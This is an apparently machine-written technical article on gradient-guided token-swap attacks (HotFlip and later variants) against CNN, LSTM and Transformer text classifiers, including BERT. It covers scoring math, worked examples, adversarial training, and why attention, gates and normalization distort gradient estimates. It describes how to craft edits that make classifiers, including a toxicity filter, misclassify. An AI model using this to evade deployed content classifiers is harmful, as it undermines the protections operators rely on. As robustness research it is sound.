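# Gradient-based text attacks on Transformer classifiers, and how gradient quality depends on architecture

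## How a gradient is used to choose a token swap

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and small edits to a text can make them misclassify it. A text edited to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Finding one is mostly a matter of searching through possible edits. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a twenty-word sentence has about 600,000 possible single-word replacements, and perhaps only a few of them will cause an error.

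A gradient-flip attack uses the classifier's gradient to choose which token to replace and what to replace it with. One backward pass through the network gives an estimate, for every position and every vocabulary item, of how much the replacement would raise the classifier's error. The attacker makes the replacement with the highest estimate and repeats. The best-known attack of this type is HotFlip, which Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) tested on convolutional and recurrent networks. The conference version of their paper followed in July 2018. Soon afterwards, the Transformer, the architecture of BERT and the GPT models, displaced both kinds of network in most text classification, so the original results provide little direct evidence about the classifiers now in use.

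### From text to a gradient

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (characters, whole words, or fragments of words called subword tokens) and replaces each with an integer that serves as its arbitrary label in a fixed vocabulary. The network uses this integer to look up the token's embedding, a vector stored in a table with one row per vocabulary item. Training adjusts these rows to carry information useful for the task. Boué (2025), in *Deep learning for pedestrians*, writes the look-up as a multiplication, which is the form an attacker needs. The token is represented by a one-hot vector, which has one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the token's row.

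The network uses the embeddings to compute a probability for each category. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are, and is usually the negative logarithm of the correct category's probability. If that probability is 0.74, the loss is 0.30; if it is 0.33, the loss is about 1.1. With two categories, the prediction becomes wrong once the loss passes 0.69.

The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, which measure how fast the loss would change if each number that went into the calculation changed a little. Developers train a network by repeatedly computing the gradient with respect to its weights and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss. The backward pass that computes this gradient runs from the loss towards the input, and in ordinary training it stops at the embedding table because the text does not change. Boué mentions adversarial attacks as one reason to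 continue a step further. The attacker keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss depends on the input, and changes the input to increase the loss.

A gradient-based attack requires access to the model's weights. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one by an adversary with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but a gradient-flip attack needs only a copy of the model. In a black-box or query-only attack, the adversary can only submit texts and read the labels or confidence scores. *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers* (2021) compares its method with several attacks, including DeepWordBug, a black-box attack that estimates which words matter most and swaps characters in them. White-box access is a strong assumption, but NIST's main argument for studying it is that it tests a system against the worst-case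 adversary.

### Convolutional, recurrent and Transformer classifiers

A convolutional network (CNN) slides a set of small filters along the sequence of embeddings. Each filter covers a window of a few neighbouring tokens and produces a high value where the window matches a pattern it learned in training, such as "not very good". A pooling step then keeps each filter's highest value, wherever in the text it occurred, and a final layer turns these values into probabilities. In a shallow network like this, word order matters almost only within a window.

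A recurrent network processes one token at a time and carries a memory vector from each step to the next. In the plain version, information from early tokens fades quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) adds gates, small learned functions that set how much of the old memory to keep and how much of the new token to add at each step. A bidirectional LSTM also makes a second pass from right to left. The classifier uses either the memory after the last token or an average over all steps. If it uses only the last memory of a left-to-right pass, a change to the first word affects the output only through every later step.

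A Transformer uses self-attention, which can link two distant positions in a single step instead of through a chain. Each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The match between one token's query and another's key sets a weight, the softmax function scales the weights so that they sum to one, and the token's new vector is the weighted sum of the values. An encoder such as BERT lets every token draw on both its left and its right context, and a classifier built on it usually takes the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text. A decoder such as GPT-2, originally trained to predict the next token, applies what Boué describes as a causal mask, so that a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. The classifier then usually works from the last position. To build either kind of classifier, developers nearly always take a network already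 trained on a large amount of text and fine-tune it on labelled examples.

### The score for a swap

Let e_a be the embedding of the token that now stands at some position, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding, a vector of the same length. The one-hot vector x has a component x_b for every vocabulary item b, and the embedding is the sum of all the rows of the table, each multiplied by its component of x. Raising x_b a little therefore pushes the embedding along e_b, and by the chain rule

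∂J/∂x_b = e_b · g

where J is the loss and the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up". This is the one-hot gradient: one number per vocabulary item, all of them from the same g. A swap from a to b takes x_a from 1 to 0 and x_b from 0 to 1, so the first-order estimate of the change in loss is

score(a → b) = ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a = (e_b − e_a) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues use one-hot derivatives. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) and most later papers use embeddings, but both versions compute the same quantity. The term e_a · g is the same for all candidates at a given position, so it doesn't affect their ranking. It matters when the attacker compares swaps at different positions.

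Scoring the possible swaps takes little compute. Michel and colleagues note that one matrix multiplication scores every vocabulary item at every position, and that it takes no more compute than the last step of the forward pass in the translation models they attacked.

An invented example with two-dimensional embeddings shows the arithmetic. Suppose g = (0.8, −0.5) and the current token's embedding is (0.2, 0.4). The classifier has two categories and classifies this text correctly with a loss of 0.30. In the table below, the third column is calculated from the formula, and the last column gives invented results for making each swap and rerunning the classifier.

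| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.84 | 0.25 |
| Second | (0.5, −0.6) | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Third | (−0.3, 0.9) | −0.65 | −0.18 |

For the first candidate, the difference of embeddings is (0.8, −0.4), so the estimated change in loss is 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.4) × (−0.5) = 0.84. An attacker who trusts the ranking makes that swap, but the true loss afterward is 0.55 and the attack fails, because the classifier still gives the right category a probability of 0.58. The second candidate would have raised the loss to 1.10 and caused an error. The third estimate implies a new loss of −0.35, which is impossible because this kind of loss cannot fall below zero.

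These errors happen because the formula assumes the loss changes linearly from e_a to e_b, when it actually curves. Attackers usually correct for this by taking the ten or hundred candidates with the best estimates, running each through the classifier, and keeping the one with the highest true loss. In the example, testing the top two is enough. The gradient estimate then only has to place a good swap near the top, and *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) found that it does this far more often than it places the best swap first.

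The formula works for any network that has an embedding table and a differentiable loss, since these are enough to compute g. The architecture may still affect how useful g is for choosing a swap.

### From one swap to a whole attack

HotFlip mainly targeted a character-level classifier, and typos include inserted and deleted characters as well as substituted ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues treat insertions and deletions as series of flips. Each word has a fixed number of slots, with padding at the end. To turn "cat" into "cart", the third slot changes from t to r and the fourth from padding to t, so the insertion is two flips and its estimate is the sum of two differences. Deletion shifts the characters the other way. An edit near the start of a long word involves many flips and would score high for that reason alone, so they divide the score by √(2N), the length of the edit's vector in one-hot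 space, where N is the number of flips.

One edit is often not enough to fool the classifier. Each edit changes the text and therefore the gradient, so the attacker has to run the network again before choosing the next one. A greedy attack keeps only the best edit at each step. Beam search keeps the b best sequences of edits, extends each of them, and again keeps the best b. HotFlip scores a sequence by adding up the first-order estimates for its edits, each computed on the text just before that edit.

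With a beam of width b, making up to r edits this way takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes. A beam search that measured the exact loss of every candidate would need O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and five edits, the gradient method takes about 50 passes in each direction, while the exact search takes about 700,000 forward passes. Trying every combination of r flips is impractical, because the number of combinations is the number of ways to choose r positions multiplied by |V|^r, according to the conference poster for *HotFlip* by Ebrahimi, Lowd and colleagues. The saving from using gradients grows with the vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so an exact search for one swap in a text of 50 tokens would take about 1.5 million forward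 passes.

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) points out that step-by-step search can miss edits that work only in combination, such as a double negative. This can happen however good the gradient is. Beam search helps somewhat, but it still tends to drop a first edit that looks useless by itself before trying the second edit that would make it work.

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) reports how much exact tests improve on gradient estimates when attacking a toxicity classifier built on a gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of the LSTM. Changing the verdict on a toxic comment took 56 random character flips on average, but only 4.5 flips using HotFlip with a beam of 10. HotFlip+, a variant that prunes by gradient and then runs the surviving flips through the classifier, needed 3.2, though each attack took nearly three times as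 long. Most of the reduction from random flipping therefore came from the gradient. Beam width made little difference on the 85% of comments that do not consist largely of repeated profanities, where greedy HotFlip needed 2.24 flips and the beam of 10 needed 2.16.

Ebrahimi and colleagues came to a similar view of their own model. They report in their poster that using gradients required one extra character flip on average, apparently compared with a search on exact losses. That is encouraging, but it measures the outcome of the whole attack and doesn't show how well the individual swaps were ranked.

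Later software and papers use the name HotFlip for several different procedures, which matters when comparing their results. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, keep the top k candidates for each position and choose among them by true loss. The *hotflip* attack in the AllenNLP research toolkit first picks the token with the longest gradient vector and only then looks for a replacement. A long gradient shows that the loss is sensitive at that position, but the vocabulary may have no token in the direction that would raise it. The original HotFlip avoids this problem by searching over positions and tokens jointly.

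The attack library TextAttack reproduces HotFlip's word-level attack with a beam of 10 but requests only one candidate for each text. If that candidate fails the library's tests for similar meaning, there is no other to try, so a low success rate from such a recipe would be weak evidence that a classifier is robust. The score has barely changed since HotFlip. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) also multiplies the difference of embeddings by the gradient, but uses the result to choose edits that make a text worse training material for a rival's model.

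### What HotFlip achieved

Ebrahimi and colleagues ran their main experiment on AG News, a dataset of 120,000 training and 7,600 test news texts in four classes (World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology). The target, CharCNN-LSTM, combines two of the architectures above. Convolutional filters six characters wide build a vector for each word, and a two-layer LSTM processes the word vectors. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could edit up to 10% of the characters. Each edited word had to be outside the vocabulary, so that a reader would see a typo and not a different word. In one case, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction for a story about Soweto's hundredth birthday from World, at 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, at 95%.

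On a tenth of the test set, beam search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong answer had to have a confidence of 0.9. When the required confidence was 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. About four in five of its edits were flips, and the rest included twice as many deletions as insertions. An attacker that could only query the classifier and tried random character changes did much worse. Crowd workers' median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.49% on clean texts to 85.71% on attacked ones.

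A second experiment measured adversarial training, a defence in which developers attack the model while it is learning and add the damaged texts to its training data. The experiment used the full test set and only flips.

| Training of the classifier | Error on clean text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| With noise on the embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| With random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% |
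| With HotFlip edits | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip's own edits helped most, and accuracy on clean text rose too. To save time, Ebrahimi and colleagues made the training edits all at once from a single backward pass. They attribute the remaining 69.32% mainly to the gap between that crude attacker and the beam search used in the test. Every figure in the last column comes from the same gradient-guided attack, so a drop could mean that damaging edits had become rarer, or that they were still there but the gradient had become less useful for finding them.

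The word-level results look different, and other authors have often judged the method by them. The target was a convolutional network based on Yoon Kim's 2014 design, and the data were film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). Replacing "good" with "bad" changes a review's meaning, so a classifier is right to change its answer. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore allowed a swap only if the two words' embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the words shared a part of speech. They also ruled out replacing stop words (very common words such as "the") and swapping one form of a word for another. With these rules, they found 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the sentences that the network had classified correctly. In one, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a scathing review changed the network's classification.

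*Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), a survey, concludes from HotFlip's small yield that the method is unsuitable for large-scale experiments. In their poster, Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the failures to the need for meaning-preserving constraints, which seems the better explanation. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.8 leaves many words with few or no substitutes, and even an accurate ranking cannot find a swap that the constraints exclude.

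Results on the same dataset without such rules support this. Wallace and colleagues used the HotFlip score to choose three words to add to the start of every positive review, excluding obvious sentiment words. The accuracy of a bidirectional LSTM on those reviews fell from 86.2% to 29.1%. The comparison is loose because adding words is easier than replacing them and the network was different. Still, the 2% figure comes from the combination of a method, a set of constraints and a CNN, so it doesn't show how well the score can work on a Transformer.

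### Two meanings of transfer

Saying that HotFlip "transfers" to Transformers can mean two things. Transfer of the method means running the attack on the new architecture with that network's own gradients. Transfer of adversarial examples means feeding text made to fool one model to another model, whose gradients the attacker may never see. Wallace and colleagues demonstrated the second kind by showing that words chosen with the gradients of two language-inference models also fooled a third with different embeddings. Neither kind implies the other, because a method could work on every architecture yet produce texts that fool only the model they were made for, and examples from an LSTM could fool a Transformer whose own gradients were useless.

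For some years, researchers either treated the question of whether this method works on Transformer classifiers as open or overlooked it. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) presents its technique, which optimizes a probability distribution over texts instead of flipping tokens, as the first general-purpose gradient-based attack on Transformers. A year later, *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) reported no other known white-box attack on them. Both papers overlooked earlier work. Michel and colleagues had used the HotFlip score on Transformer translation models in 2019, and Wang, Tuyls and colleagues had run a version of HotFlip on fine-tuned BERT in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), though both groups used it for other purposes. Tokenization was also a practical obstacle. TextAttack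 accepts only its own LSTM classifier for gradient-based word swaps, on the ground that the method needs whole-word tokens, and Transformers normally use subword tokens.

The second question is whether gradient quality, meaning how well first-order estimates agree with true changes in loss, is as high in a Transformer as in an LSTM or a CNN. Success rates alone cannot answer this, because an attack may fail when the model is robust and few damaging swaps exist, when the gradient points away from the damaging swaps, or when the search stops too early.

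Wang and colleagues deliberately produced the second situation by merging a BERT sentiment classifier with a small Transformer trained to have large, misleading gradients and almost no influence on the output. The merged network gave the same prediction as the original 99% of the time, but its gradient ranked the first word of the sentence as the most important in 99.5% of cases, up from 8.3%. In a version aimed at stop words, HotFlip chose stop words to flip. This is a form of gradient masking, and it shows that a model's gradients can become misleading while its behaviour on ordinary text stays almost the same. Testing whether anything similar happens naturally in some architectures requires making the swaps and comparing the true losses with the estimates.

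## What mathematics says about the gradient's accuracy in each architecture

### The error in a first-order estimate

The score for a swap treats the loss as a straight line from the old embedding to the new one. Taylor's theorem gives the error this causes. Let Δ = e_b − e_a be the jump between the two embeddings, and let J(e) be the loss as a function of the embedding at one position, with the rest of the text fixed. If J has continuous second derivatives along the way, then

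J(e_b) − J(e_a) = g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point on the line between the two embeddings. The term g · Δ is the estimate that Ebrahimi and colleagues use, and ½ ΔᵀHΔ is its error. If the loss has smoothness L, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, the error is at most ½L‖Δ‖².

This error bound grows with the square of the distance, so doubling the length of a jump doubles the predicted change but can quadruple the error. An attacker who edits images can move in short steps, changing each pixel very slightly and recomputing the gradient each time. A text attacker has to jump from one token to another in a single step, because there is no valid text between them at which to recompute the gradient. These jumps are usually long. Two embeddings of length r that point in unrelated directions are √2·r apart,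 which is farther than either is from zero. HotFlip's word-level rule requires a cosine similarity above 0.8, which limits the distance between embeddings of equal length to 0.63r and makes the error bound at least five times smaller than for unrelated embeddings. Besides preserving meaning, the rule therefore limits the attack to swaps for which the gradient should be most reliable.

The bound is for the worst case, and real errors can be far smaller. For the three invented candidates in the earlier table, the estimates had errors of −0.59, 0.06 and 0.47, and the jumps had squared lengths of 0.80, 1.09 and 0.50. The candidate with the longest jump had the smallest error, because curvature varies with direction. Estimates can also rank candidates correctly despite their errors. If no estimate is off by more than ε, any two candidates whose estimates differ by more than 2ε are in the right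 order.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the same kind of error inside language models. They studied activation patching, in which researchers replace the output of one internal component, such as an attention head, with its value on a slightly different prompt and record how the model's answer changes. Attribution patching estimates that change as the gradient times the jump, which is the HotFlip score with an internal activation in place of an embedding. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error on the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. Little of the error came from the patched component. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04). If token swaps behave the same way, we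 can't judge the gradient's accuracy from one type of layer, because the error depends on everything between the embedding and the loss.

Zhang and Wang reduce the error by computing the quadratic term with one extra backward pass. This would be of little use to a gradient-flip attacker, because every candidate has its own Δ and would need its own extra pass. Running the candidate through the classifier would take less computation and give the exact loss. The correction can also increase the error on long jumps, as it did on one task with the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where the error rose from 22% to 47%.

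### Small gradients and wrong gradients

Tiny gradients can still rank swaps perfectly. Suppose a two-category classifier gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999. The logarithmic loss then multiplies every score in the text by the same factor, 1 − 0.9999 = 0.0001, so comparisons between candidates and between positions do not change. The ranking disappears only if the computer rounds the factor to exactly zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in convolutional image classifiers that were trained on ballots and had reached a confidence of exactly 1. It avoids the problem by changing the attack's loss function.

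If the shrinkage is greater at one position than another, candidates at each position keep their order, but comparisons between positions become unreliable. Suppose the best swap at one position would raise the loss by 0.9, but the gradient there is twenty times too small, so the estimate is 0.045. An accurately estimated swap elsewhere that would raise the loss by only 0.10 will rank higher. An attack that searches all positions jointly, as the original HotFlip does, will make the worse swap. The HotFlip variant described in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* avoids this bias by drawing a position at random and ranking only the candidates there, though it can waste steps by drawing the same unpromising position again.

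Wang and colleagues manipulated a BERT classifier to inflate the gradient at the first word, and their results show that a bias between positions can make an attack need more flips. With the original model, HotFlip needed one flip for 31.7% of the sentiment examples. With the manipulated model, it typically used its first flip on the first word, and it needed two flips for a similar share of examples (31.4%).

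A wrong gradient in the stricter sense puts the candidates at a single position in the wrong order. No rescaling can repair that.

### Max-pooling in convolutional networks

Suppose a filter scores 0.9 on one window of the text and 0.8 on another. Max-pooling keeps only the higher score, so the pooled value is 0.9. A swap in the second window would raise its score from 0.8 to 2.0. The gradient predicts no change in the pooled value, because a tiny increase in the lower score doesn't affect the maximum. The true change is 2.0 − 0.9 = 1.1. If the old embedding were moved gradually to the new one, the pooled value would stay flat for about the first 8% of the way and then rise steadily.

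The gradient can also predict too large a change. If a swap lowers the winning window from 0.9 to 0.1, the gradient predicts that the pooled value will fall by 0.8, but it falls by only 0.1, to 0.8, because the other window then has the highest value. In both cases the gradient's estimate of the pooled value is too low, because in a shallow network each pooled value is a convex function of the swapped embedding, and a straight-line estimate of a convex function is never too high. Whether the attacker then underestimates or overestimates the damage depends on whether that filter raises or lowers the correct category's score in the final layer.

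Ranking suffers most at positions that belong to no filter's winning window. Every candidate there has a score of exactly zero, so they all tie, even though some might create a new winner. The number of such positions falls with the number of filters and grows with the length of the text. The smoothness bound does not apply, because the gradient of a maximum jumps when the winner changes and so no finite L exists.

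### Gates in recurrent networks

An LSTM updates its memory at each step by the rule

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · u_t

where u_t is new content from the current token, and the gates f_t (for old memory) and i_t (for new content) are numbers between 0 and 1. A token's direct contribution to the final memory therefore shrinks by the factor f at every later step. If f is 0.9, fifty steps leave 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005 of the contribution. If f is 0.99, about 0.6 remains.

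The gradient shrinks by the same factors, so a classifier that uses only the last memory can have very small gradients at the start of a text. To that extent the gradient is small but accurate, because the network has discarded most of what the early words contributed. A bidirectional LSTM moves the weak region to the middle, which in a 100-word text is about fifty steps from either end. If the classifier averages the memories from all steps, every token also has a short path to the output.

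The estimate becomes wrong when a swap changes the gates. Each gate is a sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is nearly flat when its input s is strongly positive or negative. At s = 4.6, a forget gate is 0.99. A swap that lowers s by 6 reduces the gate to 0.20, so the network discards most of its memory, but the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.06. A word that marks a change of subject could have this effect, and a ranking by gradient would place it far too low.

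### Saturated attention

Attention weights have the same flat regions. When a head divides its attention between two tokens, the weight on one of them is p = σ(s), where s is that token's score minus the other's, and the slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). The sigmoid also applies to longer texts, because the softmax reduces to one whenever only a single key changes, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP*. The table shows the effect of a swap that lowers s by 8 from two starting points.

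| Score before the swap | Weight before the swap | Predicted change in weight | True change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998 | −0.02 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | −0.50 |

The gradient understates the change by a factor of 44 in the saturated case and overstates it fourfold in the balanced case, where the predicted fall of 2.0 is impossible because the weight is only 0.50. These errors can also rank candidates in the wrong order. Suppose two candidates compete for the same position, one acting on a saturated head and the other on a balanced head, and both heads matter equally to the output. The second candidate scores a hundred times as high, yet the first does more damage.

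Two theoretical results describe how far a jump can go before the linear approximation fails. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only once its score has changed by about log(1/α). For a weight of 0.0025, which is the other token's weight in the table's first row, that is a change of about 6. *From Small to Large* (2025) proves that if scores change by at most Λ per unit of distance, a jump of length r can multiply an attention weight by up to e^(2Λr). Its linear bound holds only when Λr is at most one half. When Λr is 4, this maximum factor is about 3,000.

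Errors of this kind occur in trained models. Kramár and colleagues compared the true importance of components in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, with first-order estimates. Many important keys and queries were ranked far too low by the estimates, often ones whose replacement greatly changed an attention weight. When they recalculated the softmax exactly and used the gradient only for the rest of the network, most of these misses disappeared.

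They also found a source of error unrelated to saturation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and these effects may nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, so an influential component looks negligible. The same error can occur when estimating the effect of a token swap in any network with several routes from input to output, and a Transformer has many.

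A swap changes an attention head's output through both the values that the head adds up and the weights it gives them. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the gradients through these two routes in image Transformers and found that the gradient through the weights was typically about twenty times smaller. An ordinary gradient attack on such a model therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants. An attack aimed at the scores before the softmax could reduce a classifier's accuracy to zero with a patch covering 0.5% of the image. The ratio comes from a single image, but text models use the same attention formula.

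How much a text attacker loses by ignoring the attention weights depends on how much of a real token swap's effect passes through them. *Whose Effect Is It?* reports that when researchers replaced a whole internal state with its value from another prompt, freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect. However, directions learned by an optimizer worked largely through those weights. An attacker who searches 30,000 tokens for the most damaging one is also optimizing, but only over the directions available in the vocabulary, so the loss probably falls between these two cases.

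### Attention weights that round to zero

In extreme cases, a computer stores a small attention weight as exactly zero, an error called underflow. This happens when an attention score is about 104 or more below the largest one in 32-bit arithmetic, or 18 or more below it in 16-bit half precision. The gradient through that weight is then also zero for every candidate.

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, argue that underflow makes image Transformers look more robust than they are. They scaled down the attention scores, using a separate factor for each block, before running a standard attack. Accuracy under attack fell from 61.1% to 58.0% on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and from 30.0% to 27.0% on CIFAR-100. These drops are modest, and underflow may not account for all of them, because smaller scores also move the softmax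 out of its flat regions.

*When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) found the same problem in pretrained language models that use ALiBi, a method that lowers attention scores in proportion to the distance between tokens. Some of their attention weights were exactly zero. Replacing these zeros with tiny positive weights made no measurable difference to the models' performance. The change could still matter to an attacker, because only a nonzero weight carries a gradient, but ordinary saturation affects many more weights and is probably the larger problem.

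### Layer normalization

Transformers repeatedly rescale their internal vectors with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of each token vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Doubling a vector therefore leaves its normalized version unchanged, apart from the effect of a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero.

BERT applies layer normalization to its input. It adds the token's embedding to two others, for the token's position and for the segment of text it belongs to, and normalizes the sum u before the first attention layer. Stretching u cannot change the loss, so the gradient has no component along u:

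u · g = 0

This zero is correct, but it distorts the score of a swap. Let u_b be the summed embedding after the swap. The position and segment parts stay the same, so (e_b − e_a) · g = (u_b − u) · g, which equals u_b · g because u · g = 0. The estimate is therefore proportional to the length of u_b, although the true effect depends only on its direction.

A two-dimensional example that ignores mean subtraction shows the error. Let u = (1, 0) and g = (0, 0.5). One candidate gives u_b = (1, 1) and another gives (3, 3). Normalization turns both into the same vector, so the swaps have the same effect on the classifier, but their estimates are 0.5 and 1.5. Among candidates in a direction that the gradient predicts will increase the loss, those with longer embeddings get higher estimates. If u were twice as long, g would be half as large, and every estimate at that position would be halved, although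 the true effects would not change. BERT's input normalization can therefore distort both the order of candidates at one position and the comparison between positions.

In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) derived a related result for methods that explain a prediction by multiplying each input by its gradient. The sum of these products at the input of a layer normalization is only ε/(ε + v) of the sum at its output, where v is the variance of the input vector's entries and ε is the small constant added to that variance. If ε is 0.00001 and v is 1, the fraction is about 1/100,000. Treating the normalizing factor and the attention weights as constants during the backward pass gave better explanations of classifiers' predictions. It does not necessarily give better predictions of a swap's effect, because the swap changes both the factor and the weights.

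The exact identity u · g = 0 does not carry over to most decoders. The original Transformer and BERT are post-norm models, as *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) explains: they normalize after adding a layer's output f(x) to its input x. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes pre-norm as the current standard. A pre-norm layer computes

y = x + f(LN(x))

where LN is layer normalization. Doubling x leaves f(LN(x)) as it was but doubles the other term, so the mixture of the two changes. The normalization after the last layer ignores the length of the final vector, but it cannot restore the original mixture. A pre-norm model such as GPT-2, which has no separate normalization of its input, therefore generally has some gradient along the input embedding. Even post-norm is not enough for the exact result, which depends on BERT's extra normalization before the first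 layer.

Layer normalization also seems to contribute little to the total error in such decoders. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares GPT-2 Small with a version that had all layer normalization removed. First-order estimates of activation patching were no more accurate in the modified model, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The test does not cover BERT's input normalization, where the distortion follows from the algebra.

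### Bounds on how much attention can change

Other theoretical work concerns the maximum rate at which a network's output can change. This rate is called the Lipschitz constant, and it is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In the proof, one token has a zero vector, so it attends to all tokens equally. A small change to that vector shifts the attention, and the output changes faster when the other tokens' vectors are more widely spread.

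This is less of a problem for text, because a vocabulary is finite. Its embeddings are therefore bounded (*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, 2025), and on bounded inputs the constant is finite. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) showed in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that the constant grows at most in proportion to √n for a text of n tokens. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, they measured growth closer to n^(1/4), so a text sixteen times as long roughly doubles the constant, while the bound would allow it to quadruple. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* by accounting for how attention is distributed over the tokens.

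None of these Lipschitz results measures gradient quality, because the error of a first-order estimate depends on how fast the gradient changes, which is the smoothness L in the Taylor bound. A straight line with a slope of 1,000 has a large Lipschitz constant and a perfectly accurate gradient. Lipschitz bounds are also a poor way to compare whole architectures. For a convolutional network, Kim and colleagues multiply the largest stretch of each layer. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) multiplies constants for successive operations and adds them for parallel branches. After a dozen layers, the resulting bound may be far above the network's true Lipschitz constant, so the network with the higher bound may not be the more sensitive one.

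### The theorem of Hsieh and colleagues

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, offered a theoretical reason why attention should be more robust than recurrence, after finding that their attacks succeeded less often on BERT than on an LSTM. They consider one attention head in one layer. The score between tokens i and j is

s = x_iᵀ W_Q W_Kᵀ x_j

where W_Q and W_K are the learned matrices that produce queries and keys. If a change Δx is made to token j, the score of every other token i with it changes by x_i · z, where z = W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx is the same vector for all i. A vector x_i that is nearly perpendicular to z hardly registers the change.

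Theorem 1 makes this precise. If the d-dimensional embeddings are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius 1, and Δx is no longer than δ, then

E|s′ − s| ≤ Cδ/√d

where s′ is the new score, E is the average over embeddings, and C = ‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ measures how much the two matrices can stretch a vector. In high dimensions most scores should therefore change little.

The theorem is true as stated, but its printed proof contains a mistake. The proof works with the average of a single coordinate x₁ and relies on the squares of the d averages adding up to 1, which would give each average size 1/√d. Each average is actually zero, because positive and negative values are equally likely on a sphere. The proof should use the average absolute value instead. The squared coordinates of any point on the sphere add up to 1, so E[x₁²] = 1/d by symmetry. The average absolute value cannot exceed the square root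 of the average square, so E|x₁| ≤ 1/√d. Rotating the sphere so that z lies along the first axis then gives E|x_i · z| = ‖z‖ · E|x₁| ≤ Cδ/√d.

The theorem's assumptions are harder to defend. Castin and colleagues note that normalized vectors have a length of about √d, not 1, before the learned rescaling, which is about 28 for BERT's 768 dimensions. On the unit sphere, a swap between two unrelated embeddings has δ = √2, and the theorem limits the average change in score to 0.05C. With vectors of length 28, the limit rises to 39C, or 4.9C after the usual division of scores by the square root of the head's dimension (here 8). Hsieh and colleagues expect C to stay moderate because training penalizes large weights. But Lovisotto and colleagues found that the largest stretch of W_Q W_Kᵀ in one trained image Transformer was between 4.8 and 61 in the first six layers, compared with about 1 before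 training. With C that large, the theorem's limit on the average change exceeds 20, and in the earlier example a change of 8 was enough to overturn an attention weight.

Embeddings also may not be evenly spread. In a simplified model, Lovisotto and colleagues showed that when the inputs have a mean far from zero, queries form one cluster and keys another, and moving a single key towards the queries can make nearly all of them attend to it. The average over tokens may also be the wrong quantity, since a BERT classifier usually bases its answer on one marker token, and training has shaped that token's query for the task. The output can change even if the attention weights stay fixed, because the changed token contributes a different value to every position that attends to it.

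Hsieh and colleagues contrast this with a plain recurrent network, in which a change to one word alters every later state. That compares how many states change in the recurrent network with how much the scores change in the attention model. Changing a word in an attention model also alters every position to some degree, and in a recurrent network the effect of the change may fade within a few steps. In their plots for BERT, a change affects few positions after the first layer and spreads through the sentence in later layers.

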